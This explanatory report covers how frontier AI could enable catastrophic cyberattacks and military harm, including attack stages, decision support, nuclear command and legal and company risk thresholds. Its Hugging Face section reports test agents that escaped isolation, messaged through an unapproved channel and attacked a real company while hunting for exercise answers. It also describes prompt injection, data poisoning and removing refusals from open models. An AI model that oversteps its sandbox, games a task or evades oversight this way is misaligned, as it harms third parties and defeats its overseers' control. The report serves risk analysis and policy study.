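# Catastrophic misuse of frontier AI in war and cyberattacks

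## How frontier AI is used in hacking and in armed forces

Catastrophic misuse of frontier AI occurs when people who intend harm, or who act outside law or authority, use the most capable general-purpose AI models to cause damage on a very large scale. These models are already used in cyberattacks and in war. Criminals and intelligence services use them to break into computers, and armed forces use them to sift intelligence, draft plans and process paperwork. To judge how these uses could lead to catastrophe, a reader needs to understand a few technical ideas and how network attacks and military decisions proceed from start to finish.

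### Models, agents and open weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, and uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose models. As AI improves, a model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be unremarkable now. The best-known systems built on such models are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

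Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of text, images and code for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in the data. In post-training, developers make the model useful and train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for malicious software. The whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers can afford it. Using a finished model costs very little by comparison.

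Frontier models are hard to restrict to peaceful work because their training is broad. A model that can repair a shop's booking system has most of the skills needed to find a weakness in one. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink argue that many, perhaps most, AI applications intended for peaceful purposes can also serve harmful ones.

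An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal, stated by a person in ordinary language, by planning and carrying out a series of actions with tools, with little or no human direction between steps. A model on its own only turns an input into an output, so engineers make an agent by wrapping the model in additional software called scaffolding. The scaffolding passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the result back in, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or has failed. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic figures, that the length of task the company's models can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Agents mainly change the supply of labour, because they can do jobs that a chatbot could only explain to a person, and one person can run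 many agents at once.

Who can control a model depends on where its weights are. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer runs or licenses, and users send requests to those servers. The developer can usually log requests, filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta in the United States, have all released such models. They greatly benefit researchers with little money and organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company. But users can also retrain an open-weight model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and run it where nobody is monitoring them. The developer cannot recall the model, because copies remain after the original download page is gone.

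Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. If the lag holds, a safeguard that exists only on a company's servers provides months of protection, perhaps a year. Open models handled about a third of the traffic in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to data cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A state that could never afford to train a frontier model can still adapt an open one, and Boulanin and colleagues write that the open release of highly capable models could change how countries compete in military AI.

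Developers can also lose control of the models they host. Users sometimes get around refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Rival developers can copy some of a large model's ability without access to its weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the most capable models with none of the developer's controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

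### The stages of a cyberattack

Security specialists divide a cyberattack into stages, but they don't all use the same ones. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for Scottish organisations, lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The stages used here are finding a target, getting in, moving through the network and causing the effect.

Attackers find targets mostly through research. They collect staff names and identify the software an organisation runs and the machines it has exposed to the internet. Much of this information is public, and the hard part used to be the tedious work of going through it. A language model can sort it in bulk, then draft a convincing phishing email to a particular employee in that employee's own language.

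To break into a system, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a weakness they can abuse. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, groups vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. A flaw is a programming mistake, a feature is a legitimate function that an attacker misuses, and user error includes things like leaving a password unchanged. An exploit is the code or method used to abuse a vulnerability. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it issues a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so customers have no patch to install.

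A patch protects only those who install it, and hospitals, factories and small firms can take weeks or far longer to do so. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to learn where the flaw is. AI models can help them turn a published flaw into a working exploit, and Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have used AI to analyse vulnerabilities already disclosed. Models are also good at finding vulnerabilities in source code, which helps attackers discover zero-days and helps software makers find them first. For defenders who are slow to patch, AI's help in exploiting known flaws may matter more than its help in finding new ones.

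The first machine an attacker breaks into is rarely the one they want. An attacker who starts on a receptionist's laptop has to gather passwords, gain wider permissions and move through the network to the servers that hold the data or run the operation. This stage calls for judgement, because every network differs and a careless move can set off an alarm. A shortage of skilled people has traditionally limited this work, and an AI agent that can interpret what it finds and choose the next step would ease that shortage. Highland Council warns that an intruder with full access is much harder to detect and remove.

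The effect of a cyberattack may be theft, the encryption of files for ransom, or their destruction. It may also be physical if the attack reaches operational technology (OT), the computers that control equipment such as pumps, turbines and freezers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's standard guidance on the subject, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Its examples include industrial control systems, transport systems and the systems that lock and unlock doors. Losing OT can do more harm than losing an office system such as email, because a plant that loses control of its valves may have an explosion, and a wrecked turbine cannot be restored from a backup.

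Some attacks do not require breaking into the victim's network. A botnet is a large collection of hijacked devices, often home routers and cameras, that an attacker controls remotely. In October 2016, a botnet built with malicious software called Mirai sent a flood of junk traffic to Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many users could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other services for hours. Attackers also route their traffic through botnets to hide where it comes from.

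Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can take part in an attack. It can be a collaborator that makes a human attacker faster or lets a less skilled person attempt more, which increases the number of people who can attack. It can also be the main operator and carry out the attack from reconnaissance to final objective, in which case the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of human attackers.

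Governments carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them, so the user of AI in an attack may be a government rather than a criminal. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein repeats a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. He gives no detail on what the engineers do, and he only presumes that the targets are China and Iran.

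### The stages of a military decision

Armed forces also think in stages. They often use a loop devised by the American air force officer John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act, then start again with the results of the last action. It helps to split the middle of the loop into smaller steps. Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher that has been firing on a town.

The first stage is sensing. Drones, satellites and radio receivers produce far more material than analysts can look at, so software marks the images that seem to contain a vehicle. A general-purpose model can transcribe and translate intercepted speech. The second stage is assessing whether the marked object is a launcher or a lorry, whose it is, and who lives nearby. A language model can summarise hundreds of reports and answer an analyst's questions about them. It can also make false statements that read as fluently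 as its true ones, and the analyst may have no quick way to tell them apart.

Staff officers then propose options, such as an air strike, artillery fire or continued surveillance. Each option includes a time, any weapon to be used and an estimate of harm to civilians. A model can draft several such plans in minutes. This gives the software influence over the final decision, since commanders seldom choose an option they weren't shown.

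In this example, the commander makes the decision, and most of the general-purpose AI is used for decision support. Decision support systems gather information, assess it or propose options while a person formally decides. It is unclear how much of the decision that person actually makes. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A commander with two minutes to review a screen full of machine-drafted material can approve a strike with little judgment of their own.

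In the last stage, acting, orders go out, crews fire, and sensors collect new data. A language model can draft the orders and calculate the fuel and ammunition needed. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, which combines the later stages inside the machine.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines intelligence from many sources on one display and helps users choose targets. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, until 2026. Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when talks broke down. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed agreements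 in May with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models months before. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster".

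Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence about their quality. It is better evidence that the military treats frontier models as interchangeable. If a developer refuses to allow a use, it can lose the contract and the military can still go ahead with another developer's model.

Most military use is more mundane. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, runs GenAI.mil, a platform that opened with Google's Gemini and, according to DefenseScoop, was meant for more than 3 million people. ChatGPT and Grok have since joined it for sensitive but unclassified work. Fortune (2026) notes that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and much of it is routine work in personnel, logistics and contracting. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not allow users to build agents, and that work that took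 four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. It is harder to establish what the models do in classified work. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) drew on records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

### The older, narrow AI in weapons

For decades, armed forces have guided weapons with narrow AI, meaning automated systems that perform one task or a few similar ones. Cruise missiles have long navigated by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Ships carry guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that trained software to pick out objects in drone video.

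Engineers can specify what a narrow system must do and test whether it does it. For example, they can fly a missile over varied terrain and measure how far it strays. They have no comparable list of tests for a frontier model, which might translate a radio intercept and draft a strike plan on the same day. Armed forces usually commissioned their narrow systems from arms makers, but frontier models come from companies whose main customers are civilians, and allies, rivals and criminals can all buy the same product. Boulanin and colleagues observe that experts and diplomats long discussed AI and international security almost entirely in terms of military applications such as autonomous weapons, and that civilian AI drew wide attention only when generative models arrived.

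### Nuclear command and control

The gravest military decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, passes through the same stages in very little time. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of these weapons.

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later pick up the missiles. The two rely on different physics, so a fault in one should not cause a false reading in the other. Officers at warning centres judge whether the signals are real. If an attack looks possible, they bring the president into a conference with military advisers, who present prepared options. Only the president can order nuclear use. A code shows that the order is genuine. The order is sent as a short message to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers,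 who check it before they act. Airborne command posts and duplicate radio links are kept ready in case the first strike destroys the capital. Other nuclear states divide the authority differently, but each needs some version of these systems and procedures.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. After detection and assessment, a president might have only minutes to decide. Nuclear weapons must also work whenever a valid order arrives, even under attack, and must never work without one. Faster procedures make it easier to carry out a valid order in time, but harder to prevent a launch without one. AI could affect the outcome even if it has no role in the launch order, for instance by summarising warning data for the officers who decide whether to wake the president.

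### Adversaries and existing arsenals

Hacking and war both involve opponents who adapt. Criminal gangs, intelligence services and rival armies employ people full-time to defeat their opponents' defences. A system that errs once in ten thousand ordinary cases may err every time once an enemy has found a case that breaks it. AI systems also give the enemy something new to attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process, such as a web page or a captured document, to redirect the model's behaviour. An AI assistant built to help military analysts process material from the enemy is an obvious target.

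The means of causing damage in cyberattacks and war also exist already. Hackers have malicious software and botnets, and states have missiles and nuclear warheads on alert. Someone who wants a biological weapon, by contrast, must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider these steps serious barriers for novices, even if an AI system can explain them. In cyberattacks and war, AI could enable catastrophic harm without supplying a weapon, by changing how quickly people use the weapons they have, how many people can use them, or what those people believe when they do.

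Harm from cyberattacks and war is hard to attribute to AI. Ransomware gangs and wars did damage long before language models existed, and a rise in recorded attacks may have several causes, including better detection. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it.

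## What counts as a catastrophe and what counts as misuse

Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers set very different thresholds for catastrophe. California's starts above 50 people killed or seriously injured, OpenAI's starts in the thousands, and some researchers reserve the word for events that kill millions. The threshold affects which dangers a company looks for before it releases a model. Misuse is difficult to define because two people can agree on what happened in a cyberattack and still disagree about whether the attacker had the right to carry it out.

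### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and to publish a safety framework stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

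Besides the size of the harm, the law requires that the model be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

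The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this definition almost word for word. Under both laws, a fall in share value does not count as lost property. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

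The European Union takes a looser approach. Its AI Act regulates "systemic" risks from general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the code's four named risks as cyber offence, the kinds of weapons California names, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes such risks by qualities such as whether the harm is significant, arrives fast, cascades from one system to another or is hard to reverse. An official can apply these criteria to a disaster that nobody foresaw, but a company has more trouble knowing beforehand which risks qualify.

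### Thresholds in company frameworks

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, uses figures close to California's. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

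Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures. The company handles statutory definitions in separate documents and does not think its own wording suits legislation. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers use a definition in line with SB 53.

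Google DeepMind (2025) says it wants to prevent harm "at severe scale". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to cyberattacks that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

| Standard | People harmed | Damage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident; one of three kinds of model conduct; lawful federal activity excluded |
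| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53; in effect from January 2027 |
| EU code | No figure | No figure | Significant, fast, cascading or hard to reverse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Meta's four criteria, plus "measurable" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident |
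| Anthropic | No figure | No figure | Existential, or destabilises global systems |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" | Judged against capability levels |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" | Four criteria |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. A risk tolerance needs a probability as well as a size. OpenAI's figure of "thousands of deaths" gives a size, but doesn't specify whether the company would accept a one in a hundred chance of those deaths or one in a million. The review predates Anthropic's current policy, but that policy still has no number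 in its definition of catastrophe.

### Meta's four criteria

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if it meets four criteria. It must be *plausible*, meaning that analysts can trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that they can simulate. It must be *catastrophic*, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It must be *net new*, meaning that the outcome could not be brought about today at that scale, by that actor or for that cost without general-purpose AI. And it must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

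The net new criterion matters most in deciding what counts. Hackers were stealing company secrets long before language models existed, so theft alone does not meet it. A model would meet it by letting one novice carry out in a weekend a theft that once needed a team of experts. The criterion also needs a fixed baseline, because each model would look harmless if compared only with the one before it. Meta's baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. OpenAI, which adapted its criteria partly from Meta's, gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline.

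The other criteria leave out some real dangers. Requiring a scenario that engineers can simulate excludes speculation, but it also excludes dangers that are hard to model, such as the behavior of two frightened governments in a crisis. Requiring instant or irreparable harm leaves out damage that builds up slowly, such as years of attacks that leave hospitals worse at treating people. Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms will fail its test because they unfold gradually or can be partly repaired, and it assigns them to other safety processes. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes similar features across company frameworks, so these omissions are probably common.

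### One power cut, several verdicts

Suppose attackers use a frontier model to shut down a region's electricity for a week in winter. Sixty people die, and losses reach $3 billion.

The deaths alone meet the harm threshold in California's definition. The $3 billion might not, because the law counts property, and much of the cost of a power cut is lost work and sales. The attack must also involve a listed kind of conduct, and the one that fits is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack qualifies if a gang told an agent to attack the grid and left it to work, but not if skilled hackers made every decision themselves and used the model to write code and explain manuals, however many people died. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on the distinction Liu and colleagues drew for technical reasons, between AI as a collaborator and AI as the main operator.

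The answer will be the same under New York's law once it takes effect. In Chin's account, the EU code has no such condition about oversight. A power cut that spreads to hospitals, water and payments would very likely count under the code because it is fast and cascading.

OpenAI's two documents lead to opposite answers. Sixty deaths exceed the 50 in its governance framework but fall far short of the thousands in its Preparedness Framework, and the losses would have to be dozens of times larger to meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI might still act on a model capable of such an attack, because its safeguards depend on what a model can do. The "High" level for cybersecurity includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and a model could reach that level even if it would most likely harm only dozens of people.

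Anthropic's wording excludes the power cut, since a week without electricity in one region does not destabilise global systems. Google's and Meta's wording could be read as including or excluding it. Meta also requires the attack to be net new. State hackers have cut off electricity without AI, so this attack would be net new only if AI let a weaker group carry it out or made it much cheaper.

At the top of the range, Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophe. That death toll is tens of thousands of times California's figure. A power cut that kills 60 people and a nuclear war both exceed California's threshold, so a claim that AI could cause "a catastrophe" means little without an estimate of the expected deaths and losses.

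The company lists also omit a way that AI could cause a catastrophe in war. Meta covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI tracks a similar set, and studies nuclear risk as the danger that a model helps someone build or obtain a weapon. Neither list requires a test for whether a model would give a president a misleading summary of missile warnings. If the president launched nuclear weapons because of such a summary, the deaths would exceed every figure in the table.

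### Misuse, accident, loss of control and structural risk

The same power cut could come about in four ways, which call for different remedies.

Misuse means that someone intends the harm or uses the model without any right to. For example, an extortion gang might use a model to shut down the grid for ransom. An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as a blackout at a power company whose engineers let an AI agent balance the load. The agent might misread a sensor and disconnect half the region.

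Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop the system, but definitions differ on how long this must last. Meta's requires that humans cannot feasibly regain control. California's law covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and does not require the evasion to last. If an agent cut the power and people shut it down an hour later, that would be a loss of control under California's wording but not Meta's.

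Structural risk comes from the situation people are in, often competition, which causes harm that none of them intended. For example, two rival states might each hide malicious software in the other's power grid and automate their responses for fear of being slower than the other. One false alarm could then set off both, even though every official followed orders and every program worked as designed. Chin connects such cases to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly linked systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

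A developer can hinder misuse by checking who its customers are and closing the accounts of those who do harm. Neither measure would have helped the power company, whose faulty agent called for better testing and an investigation afterwards. Only an arrangement that binds both of the rival states would help them, because each believes that slowing down alone would make it less safe.

An event can involve more than one of these categories. For example, a criminal might release an agent to attack one company and then be unable to stop it from attacking others. The initial attack would be misuse, but the wider damage would come from loss of control.

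### Mistaken strikes and attacks that spread

For an act to count as misuse, the person responsible must have intended the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose a model suggests that a building is an enemy command post, a commander approves a strike, and the building turns out to be a school. The commander intended to kill people, but not the people in the school, so under this definition the strike is an accident. If intent to harm anyone were enough, every such mistake would be misuse.

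Harm from following an AI system's mistaken suggestion is not an accident if the unit had orders to check each suggestion against another source and skipped the check, because its members then acted outside their authority. A commander who knows that the system is often wrong and keeps approving its suggestions is harder to classify. The commander is being reckless, which neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes well.

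A state attack that spreads beyond its target is easier to classify. Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017, and it went on to damage companies around the world. Even if its makers never meant to hit a particular shipping firm, they meant to do serious damage and chose a tool that could spread on its own. The whole event is misuse, much as an arsonist is responsible when the fire spreads to the house next door. A state whose malware had firm limits that failed would have a better claim that the extra damage was accidental.

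### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The test measured hacking skill, so OpenAI gave the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work on set exercises in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead got round the isolation, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the exercises. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI's investigators connected it to their own test.

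The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) described a debate about how far agents can act on their own. OpenAI traced the break-in to how it had trained its models, a less dramatic cause than "going rogue" suggests. The training had rewarded models for getting results, including by cheating, and they rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed among themselves. The break-in did not improve their scores.

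This was not misuse, because nobody wanted Hugging Face attacked and OpenAI's staff were entitled to run the test. OpenAI said the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside the task, and went ahead anyway. The incident was a loss of control in California's sense, though the harm was far below the law's threshold. It did not meet Meta's definition, because OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. The incident also involved an ordinary organisational failure. One team had noticed some of the unapproved activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how much of it there was.

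The incident still bears on misuse, because a hostile user could instruct agents like these to break into a company, even though OpenAI never did. It is direct evidence that agents can plan and carry out a long intrusion against a real company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed that agents can do this particularly when developers remove the safeguards. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and OpenAI expects open models to be comparably capable soon.

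How much a criminal could do with the same ability is less certain. The agents used an exceptional amount of computing power, which a gang would have to pay for or steal. They also broke into a technology company to copy data, which is quite different from damaging a power station.

### Governments acting within their own law

The hardest case is a government that breaks into foreign computers with full authority under its own law. Goldstein mentions the reported work of Anthropic engineers with the US National Security Agency, which would be an example. The people who carry out such an operation may well intend harm, which suggests misuse, but they have permission.

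Some would leave lawful state action out of the definition because governments may use force where private people may not. On this view, a navy that disables an attacking ship's radar has not misused its software. Legislatures and courts can oversee such operations, whereas an AI company sees only a fraction of the classified facts and has no mandate from voters to overrule a defence ministry. They also argue that developers need a definition of "misuse" to decide whom to block, and that one covering both a ransomware gang and the developer's own government would serve that purpose badly. California and New York both exclude lawful federal activity, and New York's act defines a "person" as nongovernmental, so a government that trains its own model is not a developer under that act. The Pentagon took a similar position when it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes".

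The opposing case is that a government can hardly judge its own conduct. Intelligence services usually have permission from the state that employs them, so if domestic permission were enough, most state hacking would not count as misuse, and many of the most capable attackers would be left out. Governments can also change the law to permit what they want to do. The American exclusions are not neutral either, because they exempt an attack if Washington lawfully orders it but not if Beijing does.

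Some of the companies' own documents suggest that misuse can include acts by states. Meta considers both state and non-state attackers. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers show that no user, including teams backed by leading states, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Chin cites a classification that lists "state weaponization" and criminal weaponisation as separate types of risk.

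The second case is stronger on whose law should count. International law is a better test than the user's own law, and in wartime it forbids attacks directed at civilians. By that test, a cyberattack meant to shut down civilian hospitals is misuse even if a minister signed the order, but an attack on an enemy's air defences during a war is not. The test works less well in peacetime, when states disagree about which intrusions international law forbids. An intelligence service that secretly gains access to a rival's power grid and does nothing with it may call this espionage, while the rival calls it preparation for an attack. A lawful order can also cause a catastrophe. If a president acting within the law launches nuclear weapons because of a false warning, millions may die even though nobody has misused anything.

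## How analysts trace and estimate the path from capability to harm

Testing a new model shows a developer what the model can do, but not how much harm will follow. Most safety frameworks assess only capability, and few companies try to estimate risk. When Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks, the median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk if it never estimates that risk.

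### Building a risk pathway

Analysts connect capability to harm by writing out a risk pathway, the chain of steps between them. In an extortion attack on a group of hospitals, for example, the hazard is a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and the actor is a criminal gang with access to the model and a reason to use it. The gang's attempt succeeds only if it gets through every stage from the first break-in to encrypting the files. The damage is cancelled operations, diverted ambulances and perhaps deaths. How much damage there is depends heavily on how fast the hospitals recover, since one that restores its records in two days suffers far less than one that needs two months.

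Writing out the steps from capability to harm shows where someone could intervene and exposes gaps in an argument. For example, the argument that a catastrophe is likely because a model can write exploits leaves out who would use them, whether they would attempt an attack, and how well the victims could recover.

Chin sketches pathways for six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The inputs are published research and one example scenario per risk. Chin then classifies each risk along seven dimensions:

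- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the harm comes from a model's skill or its failure
- entity: whether people or AI systems act
- polarity: whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm
- linearity: whether cause leads to effect in a direct line or through feedback and cascades
- reach: whether outsiders bear the cost
- order: whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect

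Cyber offence and weapons misuse are both intentional, depend on a capable model and lead fairly directly to harm. They differ only in who acts, because AI could in theory carry out a whole cyberattack without a person. In the geopolitical pathway, by contrast, a race to develop AI raises tension until a minor incident starts a war that nobody planned.

Chin assigns no probabilities and acknowledges that one scenario cannot cover every way a risk might unfold. Classing cyber offence as linear is also debatable, at least for attacks on infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Such spreading failures are central to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a structured review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers coded published sources against 50 questions and grouped the results into five "risk dynamics": new capabilities for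 attackers and defenders, ways into a system through its data and suppliers, spread from one system to another, loss of effective control, and the capacity to respond.

Thapa and colleagues' main example is a grid operator that uses an AI assistant from an outside vendor. An attacker tampers with a source that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator accepts it. Neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, and other software reuses the same false information, which slows the repair. In a list of attack types, this would be classified as data poisoning or operator error, which leaves out how the parts combine. Thapa and colleagues also find that much AI security research assumes conditions that infrastructure operators don't have, such as models they can inspect and systems they can take offline for testing.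 Like Chin, they describe what could go wrong but don't estimate how often.

### The harm formula

To put numbers on a pathway, analysts multiply four factors:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 50 gangs each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $200 million in yearly harm. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, these individually modest increases multiply, and yearly harm grows about fivefold, to roughly $1 billion.

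AI can change all four factors. It can bring in actors who previously lacked the skill, and AI agents can let the same gang make more attempts. It can raise the chance of success through better phishing messages or faster exploits. It can increase the damage by helping a gang reach richer victims. Defenders can use AI to reduce the last two factors by fixing flaws sooner and restoring systems faster. The formula has no separate term for recovery, so analysts have to include it in the damage.

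An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each one. Suppose an attacker passes four of five stages 90% of the time and the fifth only 1% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.7% of the time. If a model's help made the four easy stages certain, that would rise only to 1%, but if it raised the hard stage to 50% instead, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time. A model can therefore add little risk as it improves on most hacking tasks, then add a great deal once it can do the one task that was stopping attackers.

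### Putting numbers in the formula

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the research organisation SaferAI, applied the formula to nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and include ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure. The team broke each attack into up to 14 tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They took figures for a world without AI from incident reports, law enforcement and security firms. A specialist reviewed the model of each attack.

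No dataset links a model's test score to the number of gangs that will take up ransomware, so the figures for a world with AI come from expert judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI pilot, defends this by pointing out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate reactor risks. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the procedure, in which the team asks experts to estimate each factor as if AI could solve a particular hacking exercise. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

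The exercises came from Cybench and BountyBench, two public tests of hacking skill. The team approached 43 specialists. Nine took part, and they assessed only one attack, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight attacks, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

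Expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases with the AI available in late 2025, and rose most for amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increases. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts reasoned that attackers who made more attempts would be more likely to be caught. Losses fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage, but this may be an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average.

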